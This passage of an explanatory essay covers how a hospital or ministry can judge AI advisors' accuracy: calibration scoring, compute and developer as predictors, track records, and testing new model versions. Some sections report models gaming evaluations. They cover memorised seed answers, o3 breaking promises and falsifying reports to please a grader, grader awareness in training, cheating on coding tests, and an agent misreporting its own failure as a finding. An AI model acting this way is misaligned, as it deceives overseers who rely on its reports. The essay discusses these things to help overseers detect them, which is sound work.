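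Human experts tire after a dozen or so seed questions, but a language model can answer thousands. With that many questions, Cooke's accuracy score drops too sharply for small calibration errors. Suppose a model's 90% ranges contain the truth 85% of the time, with the misses split evenly between the two ends. Its accuracy score would be about 0.48 with 100 seed questions, but about 0.00002 with 1,000. A second model whose ranges contain the truth 86% of the time would score about 0.001 on 1,000 questions and get more than fifty times the weight, if their information scores were equal. An overseer with this much data would do better to use a gentler rule, like Zheng and Zhang's.

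She can also correct the advisor, which would be hard with only ten questions. If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow on the seed questions, she can measure by how much and widen its later ranges to match. Epstein and colleagues did something similar and raised the coverage of their models' 99% ranges to 99%. The correction would help only if the model makes the same kind of error on the questions of interest.

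The Classical Model assumes that experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but an AI advisor may have read them in training. It could then give narrow ranges around the answers it remembers. If the answers to ten seed questions all fell inside its ranges, half above its middle values and half below, it would get an accuracy score of 0.55 and a very high information score, and so probably most of the weight. This would be easier to spot with a thousand questions. An honest advisor's 90% ranges should miss about 100 times, so very narrow ranges that almost never miss are suspicious.

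The hospital's safest source is its own unpublished records from after the model's training ended. A database can calculate hundreds of quantities from them without taking up the pharmacists' time, but many will be correlated. Calleo shows that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, then however many there are, they are worth at most about 15 independent ones. By the same formula, the limit is about 74 for a correlation of just 0.05. The hospital would therefore learn more from a few hundred questions spread over several hospitals and years than from thousands about its own wards last month.

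## What scale, developer and training method predict

Rank and degrees did little to identify accurate people, but the equivalent facts about an AI system may be more useful. Professors have had fairly similar educations, while one language model can receive a thousand times as much training as another. An overseer is most likely to know, or at least ask for, a model's scale, developer and training method.

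### Scale

Scale means either a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, or its training *compute*, the amount of arithmetic that the training took. Researchers often estimate compute as

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text needs about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Extra parameters give a model more room to store facts and patterns, and extra text gives it more of them to learn, so a larger model ought to be right more often.

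On average, models with more compute score higher. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered MMLU-Pro test scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They corrected each score for guessing, converted it to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), and estimated how much compute, release date and developer each contributed. Ten times the compute was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of success. If a model has a corrected score of 50%, a similar one with ten times the compute should score about 69%, and one with a hundred times the compute about 83%.

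Compute also explains most of the rise in the best scores. The top score rose from 30% (Llama 2 70B) at the start of the period to 85% (GPT-4.5) at the end, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the extra compute alone would have raised it by 2.9. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, so this comparison relies on an outsider's estimate, but the general pattern held when the researchers excluded all models of unpublished size.

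Individual models can be far from the average. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across the 809 models, and 47% remained unexplained even after allowing for date and developer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a ceiling for each amount of compute, defined as the score that only the top 2% of finished models exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a test of hard mathematics problems. On four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, a ceiling fitted to one group of models also held for those released over the next few months. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising. An overseer who knows only a model's compute can therefore roughly estimate the best score to expect on some tests, but not how close the model comes to it.

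### Knowledge and reasoning

Size matters more for some abilities than for others. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. They had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and gave the same questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

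Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Training a model to work through problems step by step raised its scores in logical and quantitative reasoning, and in picking out relevant information. The effect was large enough to show in the overall percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Parameters | Trained to reason step by step | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 | 11 billion | no | 46% |
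| LLaMA 3.2 | 90 billion | no | 65% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 405 billion | no | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1-distilled Qwen | 7 billion | yes | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1-distilled Qwen | 14 billion | yes | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1-distilled Qwen | 32 billion | yes | 75% |

The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model did slightly better than a model nearly 30 times its size. The two families also differ in other ways, so reasoning training may not fully explain this result. In both families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest in nearly every ability.

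A question about a rare drug interaction mainly tests knowledge, so the hospital has reason to ask how large the model is. Working out a dose for a child with failing kidneys also takes several steps of reasoning, and a small model trained for such reasoning may do better than a large one that wasn't.

### The 2024 warning about larger models

A larger model can answer more questions correctly and still be harder to rely on. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. They sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and *avoidance*, which covers refusals and replies that don't answer the question.

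Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But the instruction-trained models also gave more wrong answers, because they avoided fewer questions. Accuracy improved mainly on harder questions, while errors on easy ones persisted. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. A user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will not expect it to get 3913 + 92 wrong, so they may not check. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, except on easy additions and many of the anagrams.

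The models in that study are now several generations old. In a follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples cannot show how common a fault is. Much of the trend towards guessing probably came from developers' preferences at the time, since their training often penalised hedged answers. Artificial Analysis' tests showed that today's leading models differ enormously in how readily they guess, so an overseer can no longer assume that a larger model will guess either more or less often.

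### Why a trait predicts less on a shortlist

Among the models that Mertens and colleagues studied, one at the 95th percentile for compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. A spread that wide makes the effect of compute easier to detect. If all the candidates used nearly the same amount, compute can't explain much of the difference in their accuracy, however much it matters in general. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

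Suppose a trait has a correlation of r with accuracy across all models. An overseer then draws up a shortlist on which the trait's standard deviation is only a fraction u of what it was. If the trait has the same effect as before, and the scatter from other causes is unchanged, its correlation with accuracy on the shortlist is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If r = 0.7 and u = 0.3, the trait accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in accuracy across all models, and other causes account for 51%. On the shortlist, the trait's contribution shrinks to 0.3² × 49, or about 4.4, while the other causes still contribute 51. The trait therefore accounts for 4.4 / 55.4, or 8%, of the variance there, and the correlation is the square root of 0.08, about 0.28.

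Mertens and colleagues measured compute on a logarithmic scale, so cutting the spread to 30% reduces a 1,321-fold range to about ninefold. If the hospital were choosing among three current flagship models, their compute might well differ by less than ninefold, and knowing which was largest would hardly help. Scale is more useful for comparing Advisors A and B, since one is large and new and the other is small and old.

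Range restriction also helps explain why credentials predicted so little among academics, since universities had already selected them. For the same reason, strong results across hundreds of models don't justify using size to rank two similar models.

Overseers face the same problem when they use test scores to predict other test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests in a set of 17. But it notes that correlations are higher when the models were released over many years, because older and newer models differ on almost any task. A's good result on the medical licensing exam is therefore better evidence that it will beat an old model like B on another test than that it will beat another new model.

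### Developer

When the candidates are similar in size, the developer's name may be the most obvious difference between them. A developer usually reuses data, methods and staff from one model to the next, so its models should share some strengths and weaknesses. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier method of predicting scores from scale for ignoring systematic differences between model families. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14% to 34% of the variation in scores to the developer, depending on which models they include.

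Models from the same developer vary more than its reputation might suggest. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If the typical model of a given developer, size and date scored 50%, then by their formula the more efficient model would score about 65% and the less efficient one about 35%.

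A developer can be good at making one kind of model and ordinary at another. Among the smaller models from major developers, Microsoft's scored about 1.4 higher in log-odds than DeepSeek's for the same compute and date. Among the larger ones, the difference was only 0.05. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored well, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that either company got more out of a given amount of compute than small developers did. The data aren't enough to separate the companies' skill from the amount of compute they used. These results cover models from before April 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so they are more useful for judging how much a developer's name can mislead than for choosing a developer now.

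The developer's name may reveal more about what a model is good at. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reduces a large table of test results to a few dimensions. The largest, general capability, accounts for about half of the variance. The second is much weaker and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating software and carrying out long tasks, but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers on this second dimension were all Anthropic models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI suggests that this reflects Anthropic's focus on agents that write code. The models are now old and the companies' priorities may have changed, but a hospital could still usefully ask which customers a developer builds its models for, since those customers may want something different from safe prescriptions.

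A name also stands for how a company tests its models and what it tells the public. Baidu's model fell from first to last of four when researchers marked leaked test questions wrong, and Meta tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before a release. Neither fact shows that the company's next model will be inaccurate. Both are reasons to look harder at the scores it publishes. (A familiar name is no reason to count a second model from the same company as independent confirmation, because, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found, models from one developer tend to share mistakes.)

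Overseers have to rely on the name partly because developers disclose less than they used to. The largest GPT-3 model, from 2020, is publicly known to have 175 billion parameters and to have been trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Zhou and colleagues could not list the parameters, training tokens or compute for GPT-4, which came out three years later. The later comparison of 15 models in *General Scales* gives no size for GPT-4o or o1. An overseer who judges a leading model by its scale may therefore be using a guess.

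### Training method

The training method determines which behaviour is rewarded, so it can affect accuracy in ways that model size cannot. Reasoning training raised scores in *General Scales*. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, rewarding only the final answer made models overconfident. A training method can also produce a fault that ordinary accuracy scores do not reveal.

During reinforcement learning, an automated process called a *grader* scores the model's outputs. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to work out what the grader will score highly and do that. If the grader always rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave the same way and get the same scores. Similarly, a program once learned to detect pneumonia on X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them. Its answers could look good as long as the hospital remained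 a reliable clue.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one reinforcement learning run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each on invented documents, such as articles and memos, saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, so that the copies would have no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

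Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

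The late version followed the grader's supposed preference much more closely, whatever that preference was. If an overseer had tested the models only when they believed the grader rewards honesty, the late version would have looked more honest. In a second task, where the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports, the difference was also small early in training and large late in training.

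Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had each trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tried it on a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that had learned to cheat on programming tests when another group trained it. On a question of coding style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86.

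The main result comes from short tasks and a single training run, without the safety training that a public model would normally get. Training on the invented documents could also have changed the models in other ways. The study therefore doesn't show how often the o3 that people used would have broken a promise. But it gives an overseer a reason to ask about heavy reinforcement learning, even when a model's scores are excellent.

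Some developers volunteer such information. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, which describes early versions of the model speculating about what a grader would check. Anthropic also found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. An overseer who trusted Anthropic less because of these disclosures would reward competitors that had the same problem and didn't report it, or that never looked for it.

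At the hospital, a model that pleases graders could do better on a batch of old cases that looks like an exam than on the wards. Hiding the model's answers from the pharmacists doesn't prevent this, because the model could still recognise the test. The hospital can reduce the risk by also scoring a random sample of the model's answers from everyday use.

### Sound process or demonstrated accuracy

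Philosophers have asked more generally what justifies believing a computer whose workings nobody can follow. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, discuss computer simulations, which take far too many steps for a person to check. They adapt Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their version, *computational reliabilism*, a scientist can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following the calculation, if she has good grounds for thinking the simulation is reliable.

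They describe four such grounds. Verification and validation check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit the world. Robustness analysis checks whether a result survives changes to the model's assumptions. The other two are the history of successful and unsuccessful simulations and the knowledge of the experts who build and judge them. By analogy, a hospital could gain confidence in an advisor from how its developer built and tested it, as well as from its answers.

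Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, emphasizes demonstrated accuracy in reply to critics who think doctors should not rely on systems that can't explain their decisions. London points out that medicine has often relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, a plausible account of why something should work may be wrong, and a careful test of whether it works is safer evidence.

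These positions overlap because validation and a history of successes both depend on comparing results with the truth, which London asks for. They differ mainly in how much extra weight they give to good design and expert approval once those comparisons have been made.

The evidence on language models gives London a strong case on ordinary accuracy. Compute, date and developer together leave nearly half the variation in scores unexplained, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that formulas based on models' test results predict scores better than those based on compute or size. It would be odd for the hospital to weigh A's parameter count more heavily than several hundred scored prescriptions.

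Process evidence is most useful for faults that test scores miss, either because they are too rare to appear in the test or because they disappear when there are signs that a grader is watching. London could fairly reply that Højmark and colleagues found grader-pleasing by measuring what models did, and that nobody could have worked out the figure of 87% from a description of o3's training. But they knew which experiment to run because they knew how reinforcement learning works, and they could run it on o3 only because OpenAI gave them access to versions that the public never sees. A hospital has no such access, but it can ask the developer whether anyone has run a similar test on the model it is buying. If it gets no answer, it can recheck more of the model's everyday advice.

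## How far a track record carries

Several hundred scored prescriptions are good evidence about the next one only if the next one is similar to them. The overseer has to decide what counts as similar. She also has to check that the system giving the next answer is the same one that was scored.

### Where the domain ends

Suppose the next flagged prescription is an antibiotic for a child with failing kidneys, and the hospital wants to know how far to rely on Advisor B. B's record covers 600 cases, of which 40 involved children and four involved children with kidney disease. The hospital could reasonably take any of these three groups as the domain.

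| Domain | B was right | Rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged prescriptions | 540 of 600 | 90% | 88% |
| Children | 32 of 40 | 80% | 67% |
| Children with kidney disease | 3 of 4 | 75% | 25% |

The figure for the broadest domain is precise but mostly describes adults, while the narrowest domain covers the right patients but has very few cases. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*: every case belongs to many classes, and the case does not determine which one to use.

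A formula shows what the hospital is trading. Let a be B's true accuracy on the cases of interest, c its true accuracy on the class the hospital uses instead, and n the number of scored cases in that class. The expected squared error of the estimate is

(c − a)² + c(1 − c)/n.

The first term is the error from using irrelevant cases, and the second is the error from having few cases. If B's true accuracy is 80% for children and 90% overall, using all 600 cases gives 0.10² + 0.09/600, or about 0.010. Using only the children gives 0.16/n, which is smaller once there are at least 16 of them. But if B's true accuracy for children is 87%, the hospital needs 108 children before using only their cases gives the smaller error.

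The hospital doesn't know the true gap and can estimate it only roughly from 40 cases, so it has to use what its pharmacists know about medicine. Children's doses depend on weight and age, so there is good reason to expect B to perform differently on them, but no such reason to separate Tuesday's prescriptions from Wednesday's. The hospital should also choose the domain before looking at the scores, because anyone who tries enough groupings will find one in which B looks excellent.

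A track record on what looks like a single skill, such as making charts, can combine tasks an AI does well with tasks it does badly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. But when the same model was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a graphic, it included too much information to communicate effectively.

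### Neighbouring tasks in the same dataset

Ren and colleagues measured how far success on one task carries over to related tasks. In each of 31 tables of data, they had models predict one column from the others, then repeated this with different columns, for 316 tasks in all. One table describes diabetic patients, and its main task is to predict who will be back in hospital within 30 days.

A model's score on each task is its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the answer is yes than to a randomly chosen case where it is no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. GPT-4o-mini's median AUC on the main tasks was 0.72. But within many single tables, it scored above 0.9 on some columns and below 0.5 on others. Which dataset a task came from explained only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's AUC, and 13% for a small Llama model.

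The 19% is also the correlation between scores on two tasks from the same dataset. If a model predicts readmissions well from a hospital's records, the hospital has learned little about whether it can predict length of stay from those records. Testing the model on more columns helps up to a point. A model's average score on nine columns would have a correlation of about 0.36 with its score on a tenth, and averaging over an unlimited number would raise this only to 0.44, the square root of 0.19. When Ren and colleagues used a model's average score on the other columns to predict its score on the main task, the predictions were poor.

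Some of this scatter arises because certain columns are nearly impossible for anyone to predict. To adjust for difficulty, Ren and colleagues divided the model's AUC by that of XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program trained on correct answers for each task. The dataset then explained 53% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's adjusted scores, so the model was better at some subjects than others even after accounting for difficulty.

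An overseer who has to act on the answers needs the 19% figure. Suppose the best achievable AUC is 0.95 for one column and 0.65 for another, and the model gets 0.90 and 0.62. It comes within about 5% of the best both times, but its predictions for the second column are not much better than guessing. The 53% figure becomes useful if the overseer can judge the difficulty of a new task independently, perhaps from how often senior pharmacists agree about it. She can't use XGBoost to judge this because it needs correct answers for the new task, and with those she could score the advisor directly.

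To predict how a model will do on a task, another model's score on that task may be more useful than the model's own score on a neighbouring one. Across the 31 main tasks, the AUCs of GPT-4o-mini and the Llama model had a correlation of about 0.7, compared with 0.19 between neighbouring tasks for a single model. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Before trying a new model on readmissions, the hospital should therefore check how other models did on that task.

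Ren and colleagues also found that the spread of a model's predictions can help show how well it does on a task, even when the correct answers aren't available. GPT-4o-mini had an average AUC of 0.84 on tasks where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 on all tasks. A model that gives every patient nearly the same probability has probably found nothing that distinguishes them. Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread only to decide which tasks are worth testing properly. It may also work less well for models trained towards certainty, because they could give extreme probabilities on every task.

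These old models also answered in one fixed format, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

### The best advisor on one test and on the next

In Tetlock's study of human political experts, calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. On the scale used earlier for forecasters, this means that the better calibrated of two experts inside their specialty would also be the better calibrated outside it about 63% of the time. That is roughly as well as one season's ranking predicts another's. The correlation covers only calibration, so it doesn't show how well the experts' accuracy carried over.

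Tetlock's figure measures whether people who do well in one field also do well in another, while the 19% describes how a single model's performance varies. An overseer needs the first kind of figure to choose an advisor, and the second to decide which questions to put to an advisor she already has.

Someone comparing advisors can at least remove the effect of easy questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein define forecasting talent as consistently strong performance relative to others over many questions. A common way to measure this is to take each person's score on a question, subtract the average score of everyone who answered it, and divide by the standard deviation. Even a record adjusted this way may not predict performance in another field.

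Recent models can rank in a different order even on two versions of the same test. GDPval is a public test built from professional work in 44 occupations, and Mercor, a company that builds AI tests, has published scores on an extended version.

| Model | Original test | Extended test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
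| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

The first four models started within 1.5 points of each other, so changes in their order mean little. Fable 5's move from last to first is harder to dismiss. The extended test may be harder and reward different abilities, or some developers may have tuned their models to the public test. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are not enough, but an overseer who had picked the top scorer on the original test would have picked the third best on the extended one.

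Combining many tests doesn't remove the problem. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of healthcare work that includes pharmacy tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 48.3% and GPT-6 Astra 28.4%. That 20-point difference matters much more to the hospital than the tie.

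Epoch AI ran a similar comparison on its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got one attempt at each task, with about the same context a new employee would get. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff, although Astra was three points ahead on the index. Hong and colleagues stress that a 65% score still means failed tasks. In one, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs in an experiment returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

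Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in November these newer versions roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard. The October results were the reverse, with a gap on the index but a tie at work.

With so few tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain. If there were again 11 tasks and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The true gap could then plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 34 points. Epoch's staff also marked the work by their own standards, which is right for deciding what Epoch should automate but less informative for anyone else.

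Models can reach the same total with different strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167. (Epoch later raised both totals.) *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields but found it bad at software engineering. An index can help the hospital draw up a shortlist, but the hospital needs scores on its own prescriptions to choose a model from that list.

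### Matching a question to measured abilities

An advisor's average accuracy can also change just because the mix of questions changes. Suppose B's 90% accuracy over 600 prescriptions came from getting 470 of 500 routine ones right (94%) and 70 of 100 complicated ones (70%). On a specialist ward where 80% of prescriptions are complicated, B's expected accuracy is 0.2 × 94% + 0.8 × 70%, or about 75%, even though B is no worse at either kind.

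Zhou and colleagues predict whether a model will succeed on a new question by comparing the question's demands with the model's abilities on their 18 scales. In their simplest example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its ability on the second scale is too low, and its strength on the third doesn't make up for that.

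A hospital could rate the prescription for the child with failing kidneys in the same way. If the prescription requires 3 in natural science and 4 in quantitative reasoning, a model with abilities of 4.3 and 2.5 will probably know the drug but get the dose wrong. The hospital can predict this without any earlier cases of children with kidney disease, as long as the ratings include everything that makes the case hard.

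Two of the scales measure difficulties that have little to do with knowledge or reasoning. *Atypicality* is how unusual a question is, which matters because a model may answer a familiar one from memory. *Volume* is how much work a question takes. A patient on 12 drugs has 66 pairs of drugs that might interact. An advisor that judges each pair correctly 99.5% of the time, independently, will get the whole list right only about 72% of the time, so a good record on short prescriptions may not carry over to long ones. Zhou and colleagues also rate how hard an answer is to guess, because guessing can raise a model's score on multiple-choice questions.

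Zhou and colleagues turned profiles into probabilities by training an *assessor*, a small statistical model that uses a question's ratings to predict whether a particular AI system will answer it correctly. Average accuracy is a weaker predictor because it is the same for every question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and an overseer who knows only that score must assign the same 79.8% chance of success to the easiest and hardest problems. Zhou and colleagues also compared their assessor with two methods that learn from the text of the questions without any ratings. One used *embeddings*, which represent a text as a list of numbers, and the other fine-tuned a language model to predict success. The ratings gave better predictions than either method, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from the assessor's training.

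An overseer wants this kind of transfer, but the tests were all exam-like questions with known answers. A profile would not include a tendency to please a grader or to ignore a hospital's rules. The assessor also has to learn from one system's results on many questions, so the hospital would need a new profile whenever the system changed.

### A changed advisor under the same name

Anthropic changed Fable 5 but kept its name. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that the model scored 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, on a software engineering test at its launch in June. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported 54.8% for the re-released model. Anthropic had added a safety filter that stopped more requests, including harmless ones about coding, and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Scores on professional services work hardly moved, so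 a law firm could have kept relying on its record with Fable 5, but a software company could not.

Even at launch, a user could get an answer from the wrong model without noticing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's apps sent some requests to Opus 4.8, and that its coding program recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had earned the score. How often requests were switched also depended on the domain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that only 2% of the tasks in its test of office work went to Opus 4.8.

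A model's track record also depends on its tools. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the test began. The newer models also had better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long jobs, so the two percentages alone don't show how much of the improvement came from the models. To find out, a tester would have to run both the old and new models with each version of the scaffolding.

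For an overseer, the advisor is the model version, prompt, tools and any filters that together produce the answer. The hospital should record all of these with every scored answer. If it connects B to a new drug database, the earlier 600 answers came from a slightly different advisor.

### Testing two versions on the same questions

Suppose B's developer offers a new version. The hospital has 300 more recent prescriptions with full patient notes and blind verdicts, and it tests both versions on all of them.

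| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 262 | 5 |
| **Old version wrong** | 17 | 16 |

The old version is right in 267 cases (89%) and the new one in 279 (93%). The evidence for a difference comes from the 22 cases where only one version is right. The new version is right in 17 of these and the old one in 5. If the versions were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the right one in any of these cases, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1.7% of the time.

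The gain is (17 − 5)/300, or 4 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(17 + 5 − (17 − 5)²/300) / 300,

which is about 1.5 points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 1 to 7 points. If the hospital had given each version a different set of 300 prescriptions and got the same two scores, the range would have run from about −0.6 to 8.6, and it could not have ruled out that the new version was worse. It would have needed about 680 prescriptions for each version to match the precision of the paired test.

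The pharmacists can save even more work if the answers are yes or no. When both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference between them. The hospital could run both versions on 3,000 recent prescriptions that nobody has marked and ask for verdicts only where the answers differ. At the same rate of disagreement, it would need about 220 verdicts instead of the earlier 300, and could measure the gain to within about one percentage point. To learn how often both versions are wrong, the hospital would still need verdicts on a random sample of the cases where the answers match.

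The accuracy of two versions can't differ by more than the share of cases on which they give different answers, which provides a quick test for small changes. If the hospital rewords B's prompt and none of 300 answers changes, the 3/n rule puts the true rate of disagreement below about 1%, and the old record carries over almost intact.

The hospital should read the five cases that only the new version got wrong. If four of them concern children, the new version may be better on average but worse for children, and the hospital might keep the old one for the children's ward. But models can answer the same question differently each time, so the hospital should run those cases through both versions several more times before concluding anything.

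The hospital can't do any of this with B's original 600 cases, because it kept the verdicts but not the notes. A list of scores describes only the version that was tested. With both the notes and the verdicts, the hospital can test every later version on the same cases, though it should keep adding new ones in case the old ones end up in training data.

### Replaced before the record is long

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the arrival of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The re-release and Fable 5.1 came in between, which makes a change about every seven weeks. Both leaders in Epoch's October test had successors within a month of the results. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported the second successor on 18 November.

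If the hospital's pharmacists can mark ten answers a day, they will have marked about 500 in seven weeks. That is enough to estimate ordinary accuracy to within about three percentage points, but far too few to assess the risk of rare disasters. Even if none of the 500 answers contained a fatal error, the upper bound on the rate of fatal errors would still be 0.6%. A ministry that asks a model to forecast next year's tax receipts will replace the model several times before it can score the first forecast.

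The hospital could keep the old version for as long as the developer offers it, so that its track record stays relevant. But with 100 flagged prescriptions a day, if the new version really is four percentage points more accurate, keeping the old one means about four extra wrong answers daily. Switching at once avoids those errors if the new version is better, but exposes patients to unknown new mistakes if it isn't.

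A developer's announcement won't settle how much an update has improved a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the new models as "a new standard for professional work", but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on Epoch's tasks, the same as its predecessor the month before. That comparison is fair only if Epoch's tasks and marking stayed the same. Fable went from 65% to 82% over the same period. An overseer who assumed that every update brings a similar improvement would have been wrong about one of the two.

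A compromise is to run the new version alongside the old one, act only on the old one's answers, and have pharmacists judge which version is right when the two disagree. At the rate in the example, they would judge about seven disagreements a day, and in four weeks the hospital could measure the gain to within about one point. It could then use the new version for perhaps three weeks before the next one appeared, so it may prefer to test only every second or third release. The ministry can compare its old and new models' forecasts just as easily, but it must wait a year to learn which was closer.

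## Advice that cannot be checked afterwards

The ministry will find out next year which tax forecast was closer. The hospital, by contrast, might ask an AI advisor whether to close its small maternity ward and send patients to a larger hospital 40 miles away. The full effects of a closure will take decades to appear, and even then nobody will know what would have happened if the ward had stayed open. If the hospital asks which of two patients should get the last dose of a scarce drug, no later event will settle the question, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what is fair.

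An overseer can't build a track record from answers that can't be checked afterwards, so she has to measure something else and hope it correlates with being right.

### Closeness to the consensus

Forecasting researchers can score people before the outcomes are known by comparing each forecast with the consensus, usually some average of everyone's forecasts. A forecaster who says p when the consensus is c gets a penalty of (p − c)². If c is the true probability, the expected Brier score equals this penalty plus a term that doesn't depend on p, so both scores rank forecasters in the same order.

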